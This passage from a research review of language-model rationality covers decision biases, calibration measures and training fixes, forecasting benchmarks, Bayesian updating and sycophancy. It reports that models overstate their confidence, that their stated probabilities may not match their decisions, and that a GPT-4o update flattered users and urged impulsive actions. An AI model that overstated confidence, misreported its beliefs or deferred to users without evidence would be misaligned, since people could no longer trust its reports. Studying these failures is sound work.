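### Why the two results differ

Reasoning helped in *Sparks of Rationality* and made no reliable difference in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A model that reasons about a 45% chance of $122 can multiply the two numbers and compare the result with $50. When the question is how much of a budget a manager should spend on a promotion, there is no correct percentage for extra reasoning to find, and the irrelevant 87% in the prompt remains the most concrete number available.

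Results on mathematics fit this explanation. In *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, Qian and He (2026) tested models ranging from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.5 and found that longer reasoning improves "rationality", with diminishing returns. But they define rationality as producing the answer with the highest value, so on mathematics problems the gap from perfect rationality is the share of wrong answers. A model can improve by that measure without its choices becoming more consistent.

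The studies also disagree partly because they score the same behaviour differently. Kraishan notes that an agent maximising expected value would show the reversed loss aversion in these scenarios, and Tak and colleagues count that behaviour as rational. If Kraishan's reading is right, the largest "bias" in the study is not a bias, and the average that ignores direction counts some sensible choices as errors. Reasoning could then make a model more rational while raising its bias score. This difference in scoring can't explain the results for anchoring or framing, where the same facts should lead to the same answer.

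The length of reasoning also varied little in Kraishan's study. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens per answer under every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the limits and averaged roughly 1,300 to 1,600 tokens at all three settings. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the limit, and it averaged no more than 620 tokens even when allowed 8,192. So the study is fair evidence that switching reasoning on does little to reduce these biases, but it barely tests whether long reasoning would help. In Potash's tests, where some models reasoned at much greater length, longer reasoning was not associated with more coherent probabilities.

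The effect of reasoning also depends on how well a model chooses without it. The small models in *Sparks of Rationality* often ignored the odds entirely unless they reasoned, so they had a lot of room to improve. Kraishan's non-reasoning models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek-V3 had already scored almost perfectly on the budget tasks without extended reasoning. For such models, reasoning may improve simple choices very little.

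The evidence suggests that reasoning makes choices more consistent when the model can calculate the better option and would not have done so otherwise. No study here shows that reasoning makes a model less sensitive to irrelevant features in matters of judgement.

### Choices that don't match beliefs

A model could pass every test of probability and every test of choice and still make choices that don't match its probabilities. For example, it might assign rain a 70% probability and then accept an even-money bet against rain. Neither answer breaks a rule by itself, but an agent that believed rain was 70% likely and wanted money would refuse the bet.

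Andrews proposes a test that would catch this. The model buys tickets, at varying prices, that pay out in different states of the world. A 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the exact conditions under which such purchases fit a single set of beliefs and a single cautious or neutral utility function. When Andrews wrote, in August 2026, nobody seemed to have run this test on a language model. The nearest evidence he cites is a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that the stated probabilities did not fully explain the choices.

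### Coherent preferences can still be bad

Most of these tests concern small sums and household goods. According to Andrews's summary, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) claimed more broadly that larger models have increasingly coherent value systems and largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but that some of their goals are unappealing. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later stress-tested such preferences and found substantial incoherence, so Andrews regards the strength of the original finding as contested.

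Both findings could be true, since larger models may be more coherent than smaller ones and still fall well short of having one utility function. Either way, a comparison across sizes can't show what tuning contributes.

Coherent preferences can still be bad. An assistant that manages a hospital's supplies could spend the entire budget on stationery, whatever the prices. Its purchases would satisfy GARP, because it would always buy as much stationery as it could afford. Its CCEI would be 1, and no trader could use its purchases as a money pump. Patients would be better off with a model that wavered between stationery and medicine, even though that model would score worse on every test described here.

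## Checks of confidence against outcomes

Calibration tests compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. In most such studies, tuned models' stated confidence is higher than their accuracy.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts a model's N answers into groups by confidence, often in steps of ten percentage points, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

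ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ N) × |share correct − average confidence|.

For 100 answers, the calculation might look like this.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 points | 12 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points | 1 point |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 16 points, usually written as 0.16. On average this model is 82% confident and 68% right, a difference of 14 points. ECE is higher because the underconfidence in the last row adds to the error instead of cancelling some of the overconfidence.

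A model could reach an ECE of zero by stating 68% for all 100 answers, but a user couldn't use that figure to decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Stating 68% every time gives an AUROC of 0.5, equivalent to chance, while the model in the table scores 0.60. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.24 for the model in the table and 0.22 for the one that always states 68%, because the first model's 15 errors at 95% confidence raise its score so much.

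### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A tester can read confidence from a model's *token probabilities*, the probabilities it gives to possible next words or letters. If a model gives the letter B a probability of 55% after a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 55%. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues instead asked a model whether a proposed answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as its confidence in the answer.

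The alternative is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or as a phrase such as "somewhat high". Any model can give this *stated confidence*, even if its developers hide the token probabilities, and it is what ordinary users see. But the model generates it like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities. A model that gives answer B a probability of 55% can still write that it is 95% sure.

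In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the unreleased base model was well calibrated and that the tuned model was less so. In the same year, Tian and colleagues found that this problem could be partly avoided by using stated confidence, which was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback.

### What tuning does in newer models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 comparison on six matched pairs released in 2024 and 2025. It used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured confidence from the token probabilities of all four options. It also tested each tuned model with and without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The table gives the ECE.

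| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning raised expected calibration error in every pair, by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and 1.1 with the chat format.

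Stated percentages followed the same pattern, with an average ECE of 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. These figures are high partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, and only one was correct. A model that answered "90%" every time would have an ECE of 0.65. The results therefore don't directly contradict those of Tian and colleagues.

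The researchers also presented the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's. Tuned models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, depending on the measure of confidence. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced expected calibration error (ECE) and doesn't require retraining the model. But most of the options tested were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced this error, and the benefit could be smaller in ordinary use.

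An earlier study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), found the opposite. It compared base and tuned Qwen3 models using three measures of confidence, and the tuned versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size. The two studies measured and scored confidence differently, and either difference could explain the conflict. The effect of tuning on calibration therefore depends on the test, even within one model family.

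*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps to show which stage of training harms calibration, because it tested one Mistral 7B model at three stages. The base model and the version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. This is plausibly because training to predict or imitate text rewards a model most when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, whereas preference training does not.

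### Recent commercial models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that the researchers considered unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

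Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was among the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so tuned models are not always overconfident.

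GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. The Brier score also falls when a model gets more answers right, so these results don't show that reasoning improves calibration in particular. The "unknowable" questions also look doubtful as a test. Strong models stated 25% confidence on them but were right far more often, so the listed options may have contained clues to the answers.

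Smaller open reasoning models appeared much worse calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined the confidence that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated in their answers to mathematics problems. The models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and they repeated a few high values whether they were right or wrong.

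### Why training produces overconfidence

Language models learn to sound confident partly because of the reward models used to train them on human feedback. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that these reward models often favour responses that express high confidence, whether or not the responses are correct.

Reasoning training usually gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so any guess that could be right earns more on average than saying "I don't know". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks score answers the same way, which gives developers a further reason to reward guessing.

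Such a rule also ignores stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, the model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that was wrong 37% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly these scores.

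ECE had been even higher before training, at 0.53, and fell only because the model became more accurate. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

A model can sound overconfident even when its internal activity contains better information about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information of this kind, but stated confidence varied along a different and almost unrelated direction in the models' activity. Using the internal estimate to steer what the model wrote substantially reduced calibration error. Some of the overconfidence therefore seems to come from how models turn what they have learned into words.

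### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

*Temperature scaling* leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its token probabilities. A model first gives each option i a raw score sᵢ, and the scores become probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If a model gives one of two options 95% at T = 1, it gives that option 81% at T = 2 and about 60% at T = 7.3. The tester tries different temperatures on questions with known answers and keeps the one that fits best.

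Temperature scaling doesn't change which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. But it uses one temperature for all questions, so it corrects general overconfidence without identifying which answers are doubtful. It also has no direct effect on the confidence a model states in words.

Temperature scaling needs questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence in place of those answers. With Google's small Gemma-3-12B as the base model, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. The method only works if the base model is well calibrated, as most base models in the MMLU comparison were.

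### Changing what training rewards

Another approach is to repair the reward model. Leng and colleagues did this by including stated confidence in the examples used to train it. The reward can then depend on whether the confidence suits the answer, so a response no longer gets a higher reward just for sounding sure.

Where answers can be checked, a simpler method is to score the confidence directly. Damani and colleagues asked a model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

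R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of that one answer. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. The average penalty is then:

- 0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625 if it states 0.95;
- 0.6 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.24 if it states 0.60.

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has chance p of being right, its average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, so the model minimizes the penalty by stating q = p. Its average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

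The reward needs to include the point for a correct answer. If training used only the penalty, a model could give an answer that was certain to be wrong, state zero confidence, and lose nothing, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average. With the full reward, the first answer earns 0 and the second earns 0.36 on average.

A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it would not work here. It would reduce the honest attempt's reward by 0.67 on average, to −0.07, so the deliberate error would again earn more. The squared penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

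### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues compared this reward with ordinary right-or-wrong training. They also tested a separate classifier that they trained to predict whether the model's answers were correct. Each cell gives the result on HotpotQA, the training task, followed by the average for six unfamiliar sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
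| Base model | 39.7%, 53.3% | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward with separate classifier | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.07, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.58 |
| Reward with squared penalty | 62.1%, 56.2% | 0.03, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.68 |

The squared penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on the familiar task, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks it more than halved the error compared with ordinary training, but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 is still large. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 instead of 0.26 on mathematics and 0.25 instead of 0.49 on unfamiliar tasks.

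The model also wrote a short analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than this analysis. On HotpotQA, the specially trained model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, while the ordinarily trained model still had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted to write one.

Wang and colleagues identified one obstacle to this kind of training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the answers it produces, so it can rarely reward a model for stating 60% confidence if the model does so only once in a thousand answers. They proved that the push towards or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. After training with the squared penalty, their Qwen3-8B solved 39.1% fewer problems on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

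To remedy this, the researchers first put the model through a round of imitation training. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt receives a target confidence halfway between the success rate for that question and the attempt's own result. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 0.8 for the correct ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the average over all 50 is still 0.6. The researchers then choose equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model learns to state low and middling confidence. They train it on the reasoning from the correct attempts only.

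Researchers tried imitation training before five kinds of confidence training. Averaged over the five, ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.13 on mathematics and from 0.32 to 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks. Imitation training alone was not enough. On unfamiliar tasks it reduced ECE but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model became less overconfident but its confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly less well.

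*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training turned most of the model's errors into low-confidence errors, which a user or a program can pick out for checking.

### Predicting success before trying

All of these studies ask for confidence after the model has answered. Someone deciding whether to give a model a task needs an estimate beforehand, and the two kinds of estimate can require different training. *CALIBER* (2026) trains the estimate before reasoning to match how solvable the question is, and the estimate after reasoning to match whether the model's particular answer is correct.

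In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

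In another experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the researchers had chosen the tasks so that it would succeed on half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing.

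The models' decisions mostly followed their stated chances of success. At a given level of earnings, each model tended to accept contracts when its stated chance was above some threshold and decline them when it was below. The threshold shows how heavily a model weighs losses against gains. A model with no earnings that accepts only when its stated chance exceeds 75% behaves as if losing $1 were three times as bad as winning $1 is good, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally, and that their inflated estimates caused the poor results.

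That conclusion needs some caution because each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same short reply, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent. The researchers also had to switch off extended reasoning in both experiments, since otherwise a model could have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed.

In a third experiment, ten models were allowed to reason as they worked on software repairs that took many steps, and they estimated their chance of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has published the same experiment on models from late 2026.

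### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions, which makes the test harder to pass. In one session, a model read a patient's details and estimated the chance of a condition. In another, it read the same details and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

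If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill reflects everything the model has worked out about the patient, its diagnosis should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses 20 of them with it. If those 20 are ill more often than the other 80, the model's decisions use information that its stated probabilities leave out. This test works however the model weighs false alarms against missed diagnoses.

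All 16 combinations of model and condition failed. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three. For DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at minimal effort, the average reduction was not clearly different from zero. Some of the failures may come from rounding or random variation in the stated probabilities, because the decision could then carry information that is missing from the stated probability.

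The researchers also checked whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. The stated probabilities of the stronger models are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to their decisions. Passing both tests would not prove that a model reports its beliefs honestly, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport them and still pass.

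### Forecasting real events

Forecasting contests compare probabilities with events that happen after the forecasts are made, so a model can't have read the answers in its training text. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

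| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the best bots made a large difference, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

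ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

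Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and the systems are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had done worse than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten it, including the superforecasters. A system could therefore do well on these questions mainly by copying the market. Good Judgment similarly objects in *Not So Fast* that a system tied to market prices will follow the market's overreactions to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. It also cites Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was true in early 2025 but not in 2026.

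These contests are weak evidence of how well an ordinary assistant is calibrated. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the leading forecasters are usually specialised systems from start-ups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Cassi AI's system, which leads ForecastBench, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning before it gives a probability, so its accuracy can't be credited to the tuning of any one model.

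## Experiments on new evidence and user disagreement

In most of the tests so far, a model judged a fixed set of facts. In a conversation, new information keeps arriving, and a good judgement has to change with it. Some of this information is evidence, such as a test result, but some is only the user's opinion, and a model trained to please people may give that too much weight.

### How far a belief should move

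Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If a model gives a claim X the probability P(X) and then learns E, its new probability should be

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)].

Suppose a model is 80% sure that its answer is correct, and the user replies "I don't think that's right" without giving a reason. Suppose also that users object in this way to 20% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The probability that the answer is correct should then fall to

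0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.28 = 57%.

So a bare disagreement can be evidence, and a rational reasoner should sometimes change its confidence substantially in response. The size of the change depends on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. If they object to both equally often, the probability should stay at 80%. If the user points to a specific arithmetic error, the model can check for it and, if the error is there, should lose almost all confidence in its answer. Repeating the same bare objection should change very little, because the first objection already made the user's view clear.

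### Learning a traveller's tastes

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how models update on new evidence, using a task that doesn't require them to state probabilities. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller never describes their preferences, so the model has to infer them from the choices.

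There are 624 possible travellers, few enough for a simple program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program starts by treating them all as equally likely. If the traveller picks a slow, cheap flight over a fast, expensive one, travellers who care mainly about speed become less likely, and the program uses the updated probabilities to make its next recommendation. After each round, the researchers tested the program on 100 new sets of flights. Its recommendations were right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

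The language models, from 2024 and 2025, learned much less. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% to 58%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, while the three smallest models stayed between 36% and 38%. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%. Neither written reasoning nor 30 rounds instead of five helped the models much. Base models did no better, so instruction tuning doesn't seem to have caused the weakness.

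Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smallest models in two ways. One set of training conversations showed an assistant that always recommended the correct flight. The other showed the Bayesian program's recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after the last round, including on two tasks that were not in the training.

| Model | Task | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
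|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| | Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| | Shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | Flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| | Hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| | Shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| | Hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| | Shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

In every row, training on the program's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers. The program's guesses always follow from the evidence so far, whereas after one round the correct flight often depends on tastes that the traveller hasn't revealed yet. A model trained on correct answers therefore has to imitate choices that it could not have worked out.

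The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so success on it is only modest evidence of a general skill. The shopping task is a harder test because it uses long descriptions of real products, and an exact Bayesian program for it would be hard to write. The gain on this task was smaller for Gemma and Llama, and training directly on shopping data worked better.

In another version of the flight task, 500 real people acted as the travellers. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people like cheap flights, but only the trained models improved over the rounds. The trained models even beat the Bayesian program, which did badly with people whose choices contradicted their stated preferences.

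These results show that models can learn from examples to use evidence better. They don't show that the models learned Bayes' rule itself, since the main score depends only on which option a model picks. The trained models agreed with the program's picks about 80% of the time. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason, would gain as much.

### Changes of mind that can be predicted

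Bayes' rule also implies that a reasoner can't expect its own probability to move in a particular direction. In the earlier example, the model is 80% sure of its answer and the chance of an objection is 28%. An objection should lower its probability to 57.1%, and the absence of one should raise it to 88.9%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

0.28 × 57.1% + 0.72 × 88.9% = 80%.

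Today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which is called the *martingale property*. A forecaster who expects to be less confident tomorrow has a reason to be less confident today. Overreaction also violates this property. If the model dropped to 20% at every objection, its average later probability would be about 70%, below the 80% it gives now.

*Martingale Score* (2025) tests for the property without needing correct answers, by checking whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. A model would fail, for example, if its reasoning made it more confident in whatever it already favoured.

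Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a special case in which the model receives no outside evidence. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in context, and recorded the probability of each option before each answer. The average probabilities should stay constant across the sequence, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

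The researchers reduced the drift in two ways. They put a few "seed" answers in the prompt, collected by asking the model the question separately for each answer. They also trained the model so that its early probabilities matched the ones it would reach a few answers later. Training used only commonsense questions, but drift also fell on two other sets of questions, and the method also worked on OLMo 3 7B.

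In the table, each cell gives Llama's accuracy followed by its expected calibration error (ECE).

| Method | Commonsense | Science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once, in the usual way | 78.0%, 0.11 | 80.5%, 0.13 | 61.2%, 0.25 |
| Long run of repeated answers | 50.0%, 0.13 | 62.6%, 0.16 | 46.0%, 0.18 |
| After training, with five seed answers | 77.0%, 0.07 | 80.5%, 0.08 | 62.2%, 0.16 |

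Training and seed answers together improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. But with one seed answer instead of five, the calibration error on science questions was 0.19, worse than asking once.

Kim and colleagues treat the probabilities that the model settles on as its true belief. That is hard to accept given the second row, where the settled probabilities without seeds gave the right answer to only half of the commonsense questions, compared with 78% when the model answered once. A model whose probabilities never changed would also have the martingale property, so passing the test doesn't show that a model responds well to evidence.

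### How training came to reward agreement

*Sycophancy* is changing an answer towards what the user seems to want without evidence for the change. Training on human feedback can produce it, because if raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that both people and reward models gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user's view.

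*Firm or Fickle?* (2025) traces the concern, which is older than ChatGPT, to a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. It credits Perez and colleagues with the first systematic tests, in 2022, on models trained with human feedback. Sharma and colleagues then showed the behaviour in assistants that companies had already released.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, and that for this update it had focused too much on short-term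 feedback. Users usually rate a reply before finding out whether its advice was good.

This is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, but it fits the finding about raters. It also shows that sycophancy covers more than giving in on facts. It can involve how warmly an assistant responds to someone's anger, which can't be checked against an answer key or a probability rule.

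### Separating evidence from deference

Counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't distinguish sycophancy from sensible updating. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 tests on medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, varied who held an opinion to separate its effect as evidence from the effect of its being the user's. They asked models for probabilities about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it would be acceptable in a given culture. Each question included some evidence and had three versions: one with no opinion, one in which a named stranger believes the outcome will occur, and one with "I believe" in place of the stranger's name. A stranger's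 opinion is also evidence, so a change in a model's probability between the first and second versions may be legitimate. Any further change in the third version comes from the opinion being the user's.

The table gives the average shifts in log-odds. A shift of 0.07 would move a model from 50% to about 52%, and a shift of 1.16 would move it from 50% to 76%.

| Model | Adding a stranger's opinion | Making the opinion the user's |
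|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

Every model gave the user's opinion extra weight, but the amount varied widely. An ordinary sycophancy test, which compares only the first and third versions, would have rated GPT-4o mini as more sycophantic than Phi-4, but most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when a stranger held the opinion. The comparison is imperfect because a user may know more about the matter than a random stranger, in which case some extra weight would be reasonable.

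Atwell and colleagues also measured how far the models departed from Bayes' rule. They asked each model for P(X), P(E given X) and P(E given not X), calculated what P(X given E) should be, and compared that with the model's own answer. If a model's three answers are 50%, 60% and 30%, for example, it should give X a probability of 67% after seeing the evidence.

Most of the models' departure from Bayes' rule in these tests had nothing to do with pleasing the user, since they were far from consistent even when nobody expressed an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a root-mean-square error of 27 percentage points relative to its own Bayesian answer, and the user's opinion hardly changed that. When the user gave an opinion, the error fell slightly for GPT-4o mini, from 20 points to 18, and rose for the smallest Llama, from 31 to 37.

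The paper reports that a user's opinion increases the error when a model has already moved too far and usually reduces it when the model hasn't moved far enough. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because the analysis covers cases in which the opinion raised the probability, and raising a probability that is already too high must increase the error. The calculated answer also leaves out the user's opinion, so even a justified response to that opinion counts as an error.

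Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama on 600 examples in which its own probabilities had come closest to Bayes' rule. Training nearly eliminated the extra shift for the user's opinion, which fell from 1.16 to 0.12. Unexpectedly, the model also began giving way to strangers, and the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66.

### Are less sycophantic models just more stubborn?

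The models in *BASIL* are mostly small. Shapira and colleagues tested four much stronger ones from 2026: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from the user than from a neutral third party, which agrees with *BASIL*. But they adopted it far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

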